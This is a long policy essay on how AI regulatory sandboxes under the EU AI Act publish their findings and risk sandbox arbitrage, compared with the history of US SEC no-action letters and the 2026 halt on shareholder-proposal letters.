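The draft let the firm block publication of its full exit report, but did not clearly let it block publication of the findings. In comments on the draft, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, asked the Commission to clarify how the two rules fitted together and whether the power to publish findings applied only when a firm had refused to release the full report. If it did, a firm that refused could still see most of the report's substance published in another form.

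The draft also required the firm to identify confidential information in its sandbox plan "to the best of their ability", and let the authority presume that everything else was open to disclosure. But the parties would write the plan before the work started, when the maker of the hiring software might not know which details of its review process would matter. They could update the plan later only if both agreed. A cautious firm would therefore mark much of its information as confidential from the beginning. In the DRCF's pilot, by contrast, firms marked confidential passages after they had seen the advice.

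The final recitals give authorities more reason to publish than the draft's did. They list "wide dissemination of the outcomes" among the things a sandbox must ensure, to benefit other participants and the wider market. The draft's recitals said only that publication should encourage dialogue and spread lessons. The final text also suggests that authorities choose a language that many firms in other countries can read.

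But the word "whenever" shows that the Commission does not expect every report to be published. An implementing regulation cannot remove a condition that the Act imposes, so both sides must still explicitly agree before the full exit report is published. The recitals do not address whether an authority may publish key findings over the firm's objection. They do state that a firm should know and accept the terms of participation before it enters, so the two sides should settle the question then.

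Authorities could get more reports published by making consent to publication a condition of entry. Small firms normally take part free of charge, so it seems fair to ask them for something useful to everyone else. Ahern notes that financial-technology sandboxes use a lot of resources and directly help only the few firms inside them. Publishing the reports would help other firms too. Under the final recitals, authorities should already consider how much a project will teach them about its sector when they choose participants. Firms still applied to the DRCF even though it gave them no veto over its case studies.

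The main objection is that sandboxes are voluntary, so firms can stay away. Ahern lists confidentiality among the concerns that may deter them, and the firms with the most valuable methods would have the most to lose. The Act also requires explicit agreement, and a court might question whether a firm has really agreed if refusal means exclusion. Under the recitals, any extra selection criteria should be reasonable, proportionate and duly justified. A narrower condition would be easier to defend, such as one requiring consent to publish the legal question, the facts that decided it and the authority's answer, while keeping the firm's code and data private. It would need to apply in every country, or firms that disliked it could choose a sandbox elsewhere.

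### How much of this exists

Few sandboxes have had the chance to publish anything. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites Ahern's count from August 2025, when only Spain had a working sandbox. Five of the 27 member states were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced plans, which leaves one country unaccounted for. The count is more than a year old, so other sandboxes may have opened since. Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority used the experience to write general guides.

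The Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026. EU legislators moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 in a wider package of changes (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The package was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). A sandbox that opens on the new date need not submit its first annual report until August 2028, so in some countries followers may have to wait until then for any official account of the sandbox's work.

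Germany first simulated the process, using two start-up cases. The federal network regulator, the federal data-protection commissioner and Hesse's digital ministry ran this pilot from May 2025 to March 2026. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026), one result was a detailed roadmap showing how the AI Act and EU medical device rules work together. The final report from the Hessian Ministry for Digitalisation and Innovation (2026) describes the project as a test of the conditions for putting sandboxes into practice.

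The roadmap could help any firm that builds AI for medical use, including firms that never apply to a sandbox. But a simulation can't show whether a notified body will accept an exit report in place of some of its own tests, or whether firms will agree to publish. Ahern finds little empirical research on how well even older sandboxes in other fields work. Some studies link financial-technology sandboxes with higher investment in start-ups, but policymakers report mixed effects on competition.

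### Choosing the most lenient authority

Once several sandboxes are open, firms may be able to choose between them. Under the recitals, any provider covered by the Act should be able to take part if it meets the common conditions, and the recitals do not limit providers to their home country. Marcelin warns that some authorities may have more resources than others and that firms may pick the less strict sandboxes. Ahern calls this sandbox arbitrage. She expects early sandboxes to help a country attract AI businesses, which gives governments a reason to tolerate the arbitrage.

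Suppose one authority tells the maker of the hiring software that a recruiter must read each rejected application, while another accepts a quick look at the scores. The maker would save money by going to the second. The Act requires bodies to take exit reports positively into account, and it does not limit this duty to bodies in the country where the report was written. The Commission also wants authorities to recognise each other's results. The lenient report could therefore help the maker sell its software across the EU.

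There has been little opportunity to observe such behaviour, so for now this is a prediction. The incentive is also limited, because a lenient exit report creates no presumption of conformity, and an authority in a stricter country can still examine the software and order changes. If a successful exit carried a presumption, the choice of authority and any authority's mistakes would matter much more, which is a further reason for caution about the proposal to add one.

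The final regulation aims to keep authorities consistent through common selection criteria and templates. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of representatives of the member states, writes the templates. Under the draft, authorities were to take the templates into account. Under the final recitals, they should apply them, with changes only where strictly necessary and with good reason. The recitals also encourage countries to run joint sandboxes, which would leave firms fewer authorities to choose from.

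Templates can make authorities ask the same questions and record the same kinds of information. But authorities in two countries could still fill in the same exit report form and reach opposite answers on how much attention a recruiter must give each application, and the two reports would look equally official.

No one would notice the conflict without comparing the answers. The Board and the Commission are well placed to compare them, but under Article 57 they may read an exit report only if the firm agrees, and a firm that has received an unusually generous answer has little reason to agree.

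## How did letters to single firms become working law in US securities regulation?

The staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have published their no-action letters since 1970, so anyone can compare what they told different firms. Securities lawyers now use letters written to other lawyers' clients much as they use court decisions. The SEC warned against this use in the announcement that opened the letters to the public.

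### Why lawyers asked and staff answered

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a seller to register securities with the SEC and publish detailed information about them before selling them to the public. Most investors who resell shares are exempt, but underwriters are not. The Act defines underwriters to include anyone who bought shares from a company "with a view to" distributing them.

Suppose an investor buys shares privately from a company and wants to sell them six months later. Whether she must register them first depends on what she intended when she bought them. If she sells without registering and a court decides she was an underwriter, she is liable to her buyers even if she made an honest mistake. The SEC can also discipline her broker. So her lawyer writes to the SEC's staff before she sells.

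Rose (2026), in *Suing the SEC*, finds the same combination of vague terms and heavy penalties throughout securities law. Courts and the SEC have left terms such as "offer" and "public offering" loosely defined, and firms that cannot tell what the law allows look for more definite guidance.

In 1968 the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance was writing about 5,000 no-action letters a year. Lockhart's *SEC No-Action Letters* (1972) draws on his study for ACUS, the body that advises US agencies on procedure. He found that about four-fifths of the no-action letters from the division's legal office answered some version of the investor's question. Staff had no duty to reply, but they did so partly because they thought preventing violations was easier than punishing them, and partly because they learned from the requests what the industry was planning.

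The investor's lawyer explained how many shares she held, when and from whom she had bought them, and why she wanted to sell. Staff seldom asked for proof. If she had held the shares for only six months, they normally refused, because such a quick sale suggested she had never meant to keep them. They might agree if she had suffered a financial setback she could not have foreseen. When they agreed, they wrote that the division "will not recommend any action to the Commission" if she sold.

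Staff letters would probably not explain their conclusions. Lockhart examined 322 letters from April 1969. Of these, 218 were no-action letters that gave the facts and a conclusion. Only seven of the 322 discussed a legal problem in any detail, and in those seven the staff took no position on enforcement.

### How the letters became public

For roughly its first 35 years, the SEC generally did not release the letters. Some lawyers used them as precedents anyway. One told a symposium in the late 1960s that his firm tried to collect copies of any letters it heard about, because they helped it word new requests.

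*SECret Garden*, a speech Peirce (2019) gave as an SEC commissioner, recounts an argument at the same event between Kenneth Davis, a professor of administrative law, and Manny Cohen, the SEC's chairman. Davis called secret law "an abomination" and wanted the letters published. Cohen replied that an unpublished letter "may be lore, l-o-r-e, but it is not law". He also defended the secrecy on the grounds that requesters wanted confidentiality and the SEC wanted firms to keep asking for advice.

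When the SEC changed its policy in 1970, it cautioned that the letters "should not be regarded as precedents binding on the Commission". Its current rule requires it to release both the request and the reply as soon as practicable, although a requester can ask for up to 120 days of confidentiality. The letters name the firm, and other firms can read its own description of its plans, so they learn more than they would from an anonymised DRCF case study.

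Peirce thinks publication has made staff more consistent and let the commissioners see what their staff are telling people. But she also worried about the advice staff still gave in private, because she had heard of examiners who checked firms against draft no-action letters and notes of telephone calls. Five years later, in *At the SEC*, Peirce (2024) complained about guidance that appears in speeches, phone calls and some kinds of no-action letter.

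### Why lawyers copied the letters and staff repeated them

Once the letters were public, a lawyer with a similar client could copy an approved arrangement instead of waiting for a new answer. Rose reports that securities lawyers routinely rely on letters to other firms as they would on judicial precedent. She compares the effect to a safe harbour, because firms fit their plans to an approved format and avoid anything outside it, even if the law might allow it. A firm that likes a letter has no reason to challenge it, so judges get few chances to decide whether staff read the law correctly.

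New requests also build on old ones. The SEC's *Division of Trading and Markets No-Action, Exemptive, and Interpretive Letters* encourages lawyers to research all available authority before they write and to include the results. Staff who are inclined to give a different answer will often find the earlier one cited in the request.

Staff had their own reasons to be consistent. In the 1960s the Division of Corporation Finance kept a card file summarising its more significant letters, and a senior lawyer expected new colleagues to "spend a lot of time in the cards". Parrillo found similar pressures at other agencies, where firms, campaign groups and politicians press officials to treat similar cases the same way, and officials fear that one exception will lead many others to ask for one.

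Staff did not always treat similar requests alike. Lockhart found that they seldom used the card file, and that experienced staff lawyers relied on memory in almost 90% of cases. He describes two shareholders who appear to have argued that they had unexpectedly lost their jobs. Staff let one sell 225,000 shares, or 14.5% of the company, although he had bought a third of them only 14½ months earlier. They refused to let the other sell 5,006 shares that he had held for about 16 months. Neither letter gave a reason.

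The division sometimes refused a letter for reasons no outsider could have guessed. In one case it agreed with a shareholder's reading of the law but refused him a letter because it was suspicious of the company and its promoters. After three replies without an explanation, he threatened to sell some of his shares anyway and to invite SEC enforcement staff to watch. A lawyer who saw only the refusals would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the law. Lockhart sent a questionnaire to 43 staff lawyers, and the ten who answered thought discretionary factors were instrumental in roughly two in five decisions.

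Lockhart still thought that some of the letters deserved to be called law. He made his strongest claim about requests that the commissioners had reviewed themselves. These ended in an official decision on a real case, which is what lawyers look for in case law, and staff cited them as precedents. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* cites his remark to support a point about no-action letters in general, but the commissioners considered only 45 requests in the year he examined, fewer than one in a hundred. He was more guarded about letters that only staff had seen, and wrote that whether they were law depended on why one was asking.

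In 1972 the Commission answered the investor's question with a formal rule, Rule 144, which lets people resell unregistered shares if they meet stated conditions, such as a minimum holding period. It had published a proposal and then a revised one before adopting the rule. Staff announced that they would no longer write no-action letters about reselling shares bought after the rule took effect. A shareholder could now check most of the conditions herself, because they did not depend on her intentions when she bought the shares.

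In other areas, the letters themselves functioned as rules. An SEC rule lets companies leave a shareholder's proposal off the ballot if it concerns "ordinary business", a deliberately open standard. *The Underground Rulification of the Ordinary* (2016) argues that staff letters have turned this standard into something like a set of rules, but give so little reasoning that the result is "profound confusion". Companies almost always asked staff for a letter before leaving out a proposal, until the SEC temporarily halted most of these replies.

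### How far a firm could count on a letter

Parrillo's study, in which he called the SEC's letters dependable in practice, is a good guide to how American agencies use guidance, but it contains little direct evidence about the SEC. He interviewed people between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each. He started with people known to ACUS, then followed up with others they named as having experience of guidance. About a quarter of the interviewees were serving officials, nearly half worked in industry, and most of the rest came from campaign groups and unions.

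This is a sensible way to find people who know how a system works, though it may miss small firms with no connections to the agencies. Almost half of the interviewees were experts on the Environmental Protection Agency or the Food and Drug Administration. The SEC was not among his eight fields, and he relied on Donna Nagy's research from the 1990s and one former official for information about its letters.

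Lockhart provides some independent support, reporting in 1972 that the Commission treated the assurance in a letter as binding, although no court had decided whether it had to. But enforcement staff would still investigate a sale until they were satisfied that it matched the facts in the request. All this evidence concerns those who requested letters. Neither Lockhart nor Parrillo counted how often followers failed to persuade the SEC that a letter covered them too.

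### When judges began to borrow the letters

Many disputes under securities law are between private parties, such as a shareholder and a company. The judge may have to interpret an SEC rule that no court has ruled on but that SEC staff have already addressed in a letter. *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters* (Nagy, 1998) found that many courts accepted the staff's reading as if it were an official interpretation by the full Commission, without analysing the rule themselves. Judges also disagreed about what the letters were, variously calling them law, orders, rulings, informal opinions and prosecutorial decisions.

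In 1997, a federal court in New York gave an awkward justification for deferring to no-action letters. It repeated an appeals court's 1995 holding that the letters leave everyone's legal rights and duties unchanged, concluded that they were therefore interpretations, and held that they were entitled to deference. Go Syfert's *New York City Employees' Ret. Sys. v. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n*, a database entry on an earlier appeal, quotes this reasoning. A letter could therefore be too informal to appeal and still influence the outcome of someone else's case.

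Nagy argued that judges were wrong to defer to letters automatically, and proposed a framework to help them scrutinise a letter before relying on it. The Supreme Court has since moved closer to her view. In 2000 it held that agency opinion letters do not qualify for the strongest form of deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In 2024 it abolished that form of deference in *Loper Bright*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

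Courts may still give an agency's view some respect, known as *Skidmore* respect after a 1944 case. The amount depends on whether the agency considered the question carefully, reasoned well and has been consistent. National Law Review's *United States* (2026) describes one of the first SEC cases to apply the new approach. The SEC accused a man of misleading his clients and argued that he was an investment adviser because he expected to be paid later. A lower court accepted this, relying on the SEC's long-standing interpretation. The appeals court set aside his liability under the law on investment advisers and sent the case back because the lower court had not interpreted the statute for itself.

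That interpretation came from the SEC itself. A staff letter has less authority, and courts would give most letters little weight under *Skidmore* because they contain so little reasoning. A long line of consistent letters might carry more weight than a single one. The legal argument in the published request might also persuade a judge, but it was written by a lawyer paid to get a favourable answer.

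*Loper Bright* concerned statutes, but many no-action letters interpret the SEC's own rules. In 2019, the Supreme Court had already limited deference to agencies' readings of their own rules, holding that a reading must at least be the agency's official position. SEC staff routinely state that they do not speak for the Commission, so their letters will rarely qualify for deference.

This matters less to most followers than it might seem, because the SEC still chooses whom to pursue and its staff still write the letters. But a no-action letter never prevented private lawsuits. If the investor in the earlier example sold her shares relying on the staff's letter and a buyer sued her, the judge would now have less reason than in the 1990s to accept the staff's view of the law.

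### The 2004 letters on proxy advisers

Fund managers vote at company meetings on behalf of their clients, and many buy recommendations from specialist firms called proxy advisers. An SEC rule requires managers to have written procedures for voting in their clients' best interests and for dealing with conflicts of interest. For example, a manager that runs a company's pension fund and also holds the company's shares for other clients might be tempted to side with its directors to keep the pension business. When the SEC made the rule, it said a manager could show that a conflict had not affected its vote by following a policy set in advance and based on an independent third party's recommendations.

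A proxy adviser could supply those recommendations, but some proxy advisers had a conflict too, because they sold corporate governance advice to companies whose votes they analysed. In 2004, two of them, Egan-Jones and Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), asked SEC staff what this meant for their independence.

According to *SEC No-Action Letters on Investment Adviser Responsibilities in Voting Client Proxies* (Wolosky, Freedman and Berenblat, 2018), SEC staff told Egan-Jones that being paid by a company for governance advice "generally would not affect the firm's independence" from a fund manager. But they said the manager should first establish that the proxy adviser was competent and could give impartial recommendations. The manager should also require it to disclose relevant facts about its relationship with the company, such as how much the company paid.

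ISS asked whether managers had to investigate its relationship with each company separately. Staff replied that a manager could instead do a "thorough review" of the proxy adviser's procedures for handling conflicts, including how well they worked in practice. Staff took no position on whether ISS's own procedures were good enough.

The fund managers had to comply with the rule, not the two proxy advisers that requested the letters, so almost everyone who used the letters was a follower. The advisers had asked questions whose answers would reassure their customers, much as the maker of the hiring software might ask a regulator what employers should check before trusting its product.

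According to Wolosky and colleagues, managers came to believe relying on a proxy adviser in line with the letters would protect them from conflicts and fulfil their duty to clients. Davis Polk's *In Advance of Roundtable, SEC Withdraws Letters on Investment Advisers’ Reliance* (2018) reports the main criticism, that the staff had unintentionally endorsed the use of proxy advisers. Lawyers said a recommendation could "cleanse" a manager's vote. Business groups and many Republicans in Congress thought proxy advisers had therefore gained too much influence over companies.

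Much of what staff wrote was a norm managers could use. They learned that consulting income did not automatically disqualify a proxy adviser, and they learned what to ask before relying on one. The loophole arose when a manager bought an adviser's recommendations without asking those questions. That manager had not done what staff described, just as the employer whose recruiter approves rejections in batches has not provided the human review the regulator approved.

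The ISS letter also left a gap, because even a manager who read it carefully and complied fully could miss the conflict that had prompted the question. The manager could review ISS's procedures thoroughly, find them sound, and then follow a recommendation on a company without learning that the company was paying ISS. Staff had a reasonable case for allowing this, because a manager with shares in hundreds of companies would struggle to investigate ISS's relationship with each one.

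The damage the loophole did is harder to estimate. The critics' account of the incentives is plausible, but it includes no count of managers who skipped the review. Robert Jackson, an SEC commissioner who opposed the withdrawal, said there was little proof that proxy advisers had too much power and that research showed the claim was "vastly overstated".

Staff withdrew both letters on 13 September 2018, after 14 years. They said they wanted to help discussion at a public meeting on shareholder voting planned for November. Managers had some warning, because the House of Representatives had passed a bill the previous year that would have required the withdrawal, but staff gave them no transition period.

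The withdrawal of the two letters was also puzzling because it was incomplete. Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Staff Withdraws Proxy Advisory Guidance Ahead of Fall Roundtable* (2018) points out that staff left in place a 2014 bulletin on the same subject, which cited the letters as authority. On the day of the withdrawal, SEC chairman Jay Clayton issued a reminder that staff statements create no enforceable rights or obligations.

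ISS's general counsel responded that lobbyists had "created a mythology" around the letters and that withdrawing them changed neither the law nor the way managers could use proxy advisers. He was partly right, because the managers' duty came from the rule. But ISS would seem to have had little reason to ask for a letter if the letters had never mattered. They probably mattered most in the early years, when they made managers feel safe buying recommendations. By 2018 the practice was well established and the bulletin supported it. In 2019 Peirce said that staff should never have issued the letters, and remarked on the industry that had grown up around them despite their "purportedly limited reach".

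### Letters that teach other firms too little

Staff can avoid accidentally setting an industry standard by answering only the easiest questions and attaching conditions to their answers. But this creates a different problem, as the SEC's letters on crypto-assets show.

Companies that issue digital tokens need to know whether the tokens are securities, because they must normally register securities. US courts decide this with the *Howey* test, which comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case. A token sale counts as a sale of securities if people invest money in a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others.

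In April 2019 SEC staff issued their first no-action letter on a token, to a charter airline called TurnKey Jet. Customers would buy tokens for a dollar each and spend them on flights. According to National Law Review's *SEC Issues TurnKey Jet, Inc. No-Action Letter*, staff noted that the tokens would be usable as soon as they went on sale and that customers could transfer them only within the company's platform. The company could buy tokens back only at a discount. Staff replied one day after the date on the request, which suggests the two sides had settled these terms beforehand.

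Peirce (2019), in *How We Howey*, objected that the letter might make securities law seem broader than it was, because the tokens were little more than gift cards and clearly not securities. She asked whether a Starbucks card was a security. She also complained that staff had effectively imposed conditions on something outside securities law. A company that lets customers give their gift cards to friends might now wonder whether to call a securities lawyer.

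Peirce's criticism of the TurnKey letter is persuasive. The difficult cases in 2019 involved companies that sold tokens to raise money for a service they had not yet built, and the letter was too narrow to help them determine whether they were selling securities. On the same day, staff published a general framework for applying *Howey*, but it was too broad to help. Peirce counted 38 considerations in it and doubted that anyone but an experienced securities lawyer would know which ones mattered.

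Staff issued at least two more token letters, in July 2019 and November 2020. They issued none under President Biden, according to Pryor Cashman's *No Trouble for DoubleZero*. Firms had become wary of asking. Axios' *SEC issues rare "no-action" letter for crypto token* (2025) reports industry complaints that accepting the SEC's invitation to "come in and talk to us" only led to enforcement. In February 2025 Peirce, by then head of the SEC's new crypto task force, publicly invited firms to request no-action letters.

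One of the firms that accepted was the DoubleZero Foundation. It supports a network that pools spare capacity on private fibre-optic cables and sells it to users who want faster connections than the ordinary internet provides. The network pays the cable owners in tokens called 2Z, and also pays the people who maintain its records. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Staff Issues No-Action Relief for DePIN DoubleZero*, the foundation concentrated on the last part of the *Howey* test, arguing that the cable owners would earn tokens through their own work and so would not expect profits from the efforts of others.

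On 29 September 2025, four days after the date on the request, staff replied that they would not recommend enforcement if the foundation made these payments without registering the tokens. The reply contained no legal analysis and applied only to the facts in the request.

Lawyers generalised from the DoubleZero letter almost immediately. Cooley (2025), which advised DoubleZero, publicised an article that called the letter a "blueprint" for future projects. *Crypto* (2025), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, called it a "roadmap". Morrison Foerster was more careful, but still inferred that staff might not object to a foundation that provides some support services, as long as other participants do the essential work.

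DoubleZero's letter is more useful than TurnKey's because it addressed a harder question and the published request sets out a full argument. Latham & Watkins' *SEC Staff Issues No-Action Letter for DePIN Token Distributions* (2025) quotes a supporting statement in which Peirce wrote that the economic reality of such projects "differs fundamentally" from raising capital. But she was speaking for herself, and the staff did not adopt her reasoning or the foundation's.

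Another firm relying on the letter therefore cannot tell which facts decided the matter. DoubleZero stressed that supplying cable capacity takes time, skill and regular maintenance, and is not "plug-and-play". Another network might pay people in tokens for keeping a small box plugged into their home internet connection. These people supply something useful, as the cable owners do, but they do almost no work. The network is probably safe if the staff were persuaded by the fact that DoubleZero's tokens paid for a service, but it may be selling unregistered securities if they were persuaded by the effort involved.

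Eight weeks later, staff issued another letter to a company called Fuse, whose token is meant for consumer use, not investment. Fallon, Wink and colleagues (2025) wrote in *SEC Staff Issues No-Action Letter for Fuse Crypto Token* that staff were "carving out real-world utility tokens from the securities laws". Staff have no power to do that, and had promised only not to recommend enforcement against Fuse. If someone who had bought another company's token brought a claim, the court would apply *Howey* for itself.

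## What happened when the US securities regulator stopped answering?

For decades, SEC staff wrote letters saying whether they agreed with companies that wanted to keep a shareholder's proposal off the annual meeting ballot. On 17 November 2025, they stopped giving their views in almost all cases. The old letters stayed public, so the following season gives some idea of how much influence staff letters have once staff stop adding to them. Companies tried to exclude far fewer proposals, but the share of proposals they left out hardly changed.

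Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, shareholders who meet certain conditions can put a proposal in a company's proxy materials, the documents it sends out so that shareholders can vote without attending the meeting. The company may leave a proposal out on procedural grounds, such as missing proof of share ownership, or on substantive grounds, for example because the proposal concerns ordinary business or the company has already substantially implemented it. The company must give the SEC and the shareholder its reasons at least 80 days before it files the final materials.

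Companies never had to ask whether staff agreed with excluding a shareholder proposal. But *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience and Takeaways for the 2027 Season* (Gerber and Gim, 2026) explains that investors and proxy advisers accepted the staff's answer even when they would have liked a vote. A company with a favourable letter could therefore exclude a proposal without damaging its reputation.

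### What staff withdrew and what they left in place

In their announcement (SEC, 2025), staff blamed a backlog of other filings after a long government shutdown and pointed to the "extensive body of guidance" that companies and shareholders already had. A company could still get a short reply if it stated without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion in the rule, earlier published guidance or court decisions. Staff would then reply that they did not object, relying only on the company's word. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports 158 such replies to about 191 notices.

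The old letters were thus part of the reason staff stopped writing new ones. But staff also wrote in a footnote that a company could have a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal even if staff had once refused to agree that the same proposal could be excluded, so a company could cite a favourable letter and disregard an unfavourable one.

Staff would still answer one kind of request, about proposals that might be improper under state law, because they thought companies had too little guidance on that question. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had publicly invited companies to test it, but none did.

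### Fewer attempts, but a similar share of exclusions

Morrison (2026) published the best full-season figures, from the data firm Proxy Analytics, in *2026 No-Action and Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Season in Review*. The table also gives the counts from Zepralka and colleagues and from Cooley's *Proxy Season Recap* (2026). "Letters" covers both requests for the staff's agreement and the plain notices of exclusion that largely replaced them.

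| Measure | 2025 season | 2026 season | Source and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals submitted | 951 | About 789 | Zepralka and colleagues, season still under way |
| Proposals submitted | 864 | 726 | Morrison, July to June |
| Letters from companies | 355 | 227 | Morrison, July to June |
| Letters from companies | 360 | 170 | Cooley, November to the end of May |
| Share of proposals challenged | 39% | 30% | Morrison, July to June |
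| Proposals excluded | 192 (22%) | 174 (24%) | Morrison, July to June |

Companies sent 36% fewer letters by Proxy Analytics' count and 53% fewer by Cooley's. The figures differ mostly because the counts start at different times. Proxy Analytics begins its season in July, so its 227 letters include some that companies sent before the halt, when they still expected an answer. Cooley counts only letters sent under the new policy. The sources must also differ in what they track, because Cooley found more letters in seven months of the 2025 season than Proxy Analytics found in twelve.

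*Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (Holt, Purcell and Zagoroff, 2026), by analysts at the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, reports a 48.5% fall in the number of notices companies sent. The count leaves out withdrawn notices and any 2026 notice sent before 17 November. The paper mentions no matching cut-off for 2025, so it may overstate the fall a little. But Cooley compares roughly the same months in both years and finds a slightly larger fall. Companies therefore probably sent about half as many notices after the halt as they had a year earlier.

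Exclusions fell much less than letters did. In the Proxy Analytics data, companies left out 54 proposals for every 100 letters in 2025 and 77 in 2026. Under the old system, a company lost little by asking to exclude a weak case, and staff could refuse. Once staff stopped answering, companies seem to have dropped many of their weaker cases themselves.

### Why companies tried less often

The number of letters fell partly because there were fewer proposals. If companies had written letters at the same rate per proposal as in 2025, Proxy Analytics would have counted about 298 in 2026 instead of 227, so the fall in proposals explains a little under half of the drop in letters. On Cooley's figures, it explains just over a quarter. Holt and colleagues attribute the decline in proposals to longer-term trends, including SEC guidance from before the halt that made environmental and social proposals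 easier to exclude.

The absence of Chris Mueller, an individual shareholder who repeatedly failed to prove that he was eligible to submit proposals, also affects the comparison. Companies filed 44 notices to exclude his proposals in 2025, and he submitted none in 2026. If Proxy Analytics counted all 44 notices, then without him the share of proposals that companies challenged would still have fallen, but from about 36% to 30% instead of from 39% to 30%, which is a third less than the published decline.

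Fear of lawsuits, bad publicity and votes against directors probably explains much of what is left. Many of the proposals were going to lose the vote anyway, so including them did little harm. Gerber and Gim write that in many cases "the juice was not worth the squeeze". The timing also fits, since Cooley found that companies began to use broader arguments in February, then pulled back late that month when shareholders filed the first lawsuits.

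Fear of investors is consistent with the explanation that the letters mattered, because a staff letter used to spare the company that fear. Without one, the company had to defend its own decision.

The reaction was mild. Gerber and Gim looked at about 100 governance committee chairs who were up for re-election at companies that had excluded proposals. Only a dozen got less than 85% of the vote, mostly, it appears, for reasons other than the exclusions. The proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis almost never changed a voting recommendation because of an exclusion. Companies that held back in 2026 may therefore be more willing to exclude proposals next time.

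The effect of expected changes to the rule is harder to assess. A month before the halt, Atkins had called for "a fundamental reassessment" of Rule 14a-8. His call may have discouraged some shareholders from submitting proposals and some companies from fighting them, but none of the counts can separate this effect from that of the halt. Zepralka and colleagues warn that the season's unusual circumstances make it an unreliable guide to future trends.

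### How companies used the old letters

Many companies were reluctant to exclude a proposal on a ground that staff "precedent" did not support, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC ends shareholder proposal no-action relief process* (2026). The law firm tells clients that the old staff letters are still valuable as precedents. Cooley's data are consistent with this reluctance. The share of letters using the ordinary-business argument, which depends heavily on judgement, fell from 56% in 2025 to 33% in 2026.

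The notices that companies did send looked much like the old requests but were often shorter. Holt and colleagues found that the average number of grounds fell from 1.95 to 1.54, presumably because companies no longer had to persuade staff.

The exclusions themselves are less reassuring. Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty* (2026) summarises a report that compared them with earlier staff letters. By mid-April companies had excluded 155 proposals, about 43 of them on the ground that they concerned ordinary business. The earlier letters did not clearly settle the question in roughly 64% of those 43 cases and appeared to contradict the exclusion in another 22%, which leaves about six exclusions with clear support.

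These findings are compatible with A&O Shearman's, because a company that found no supporting letter and gave up would not appear among the exclusions. The numbers are small, though. The report also argues for bringing back the staff's replies, so it may use a strict standard for what contradicts an old letter. More importantly, it found that most of the unsettled cases involved new or revised proposals. Shareholders keep changing what they ask for, so a fixed stock of letters will cover less each year.

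Companies also relied more on the argument that they had already substantially done what a proposal asked. This argument accounted for 23% of exclusions, compared with less than 12% in each of the previous two seasons. Companies may be using it as a loophole, since "substantially" is vague and no official now checks the claim, or more of them may really have made the changes.

Shareholders with money to sue fared better than those without. Holt and colleagues report that the share of notices aimed at asset managers, pension funds and mission-driven investors fell by more than half, while the share aimed at John Chevedden, an individual who submits proposals to a great many companies, nearly doubled. Companies seem to have avoided the institutions more than they targeted Chevedden. He was behind about 45% of the excluded proposals, but Chairman Atkins said in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure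 Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (2026) that one individual, almost certainly Chevedden, was also behind about 41% of the proposals that reached a vote.

### The six lawsuits

Shareholders brought six lawsuits of this kind in February and March 2026. They had brought fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years, according to Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026).

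| Company | Who sued | Proposal | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | New York City pension funds | Publish workforce diversity data | Settled in nine days; 28.7% voted for it |
| PepsiCo | A shareholder represented by the animal-rights group PETA | Report on treatment of animals by suppliers | Settled in a day; 9% voted for it |
| Axon | Nathan Cummings Foundation | Disclose political spending | Settled; Axon will disclose it for five years |
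| UnitedHealth | Fonds des Missions, a Canadian charity | Report on how its acquisitions affected health care | Judge refused to order a vote; charity dropped the case |
| Chubb | As You Sow, a shareholder campaign group | Study suing those responsible for climate losses | Judge refused to order a vote; case still pending in August |
| BJ's Wholesale Club | New York State's pension fund | Assess deforestation risks | Judge ordered BJ's to include it; fund withdrew it before the meeting |

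The three cases that produced rulings all concerned ordinary business. The SEC has long said that a proposal on an ordinary matter can still go to a vote if it focuses on a social policy important enough to transcend day-to-day business. Jones Day's *Recent Shareholder Proposal Litigation Underscores The Need For Shareholder Proposal Reform* (2026) compares how the judges applied this test. The judge in the BJ's case thought the proposal focused on deforestation. The judge in the Chubb case thought As You Sow had not shown that its proposal focused on climate change rather than on the insurer's routine decisions about whom to sue after paying a claim. She said she might change her mind after hearing more argument (Ervine 2026).

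Jones Day thinks the three decisions are consistent but produce a perverse result. A proposal only loosely connected to the company's business gets a vote, while one that bears directly on it does not. Jones Day wants the rule changed, but its criticism is fair. It also suggests why the old letters, which give little reasoning, may be of limited help to a judge deciding what a proposal "focuses" on.

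Courts owe the old letters little deference, but it is still unsettled how much weight judges will give them in practice. Jones Day raised the question in March. Two months later it compared the rulings and explained them through the SEC's general test, without discussing any individual letter. The rulings were also provisional. *District Courts Weigh in on Shareholder Proposal Exclusions* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes each as a forecast of who was likely to win.

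### Did companies ever need the letters?

In July, Atkins called the season a "proof of concept". He compared the letters to training wheels that companies and shareholders had relied on out of habit. Some good evidence supports his view. Companies did not exclude proposals wholesale, and the six lawsuits concerned fewer than 4% of the proposals that companies moved to exclude after the halt.

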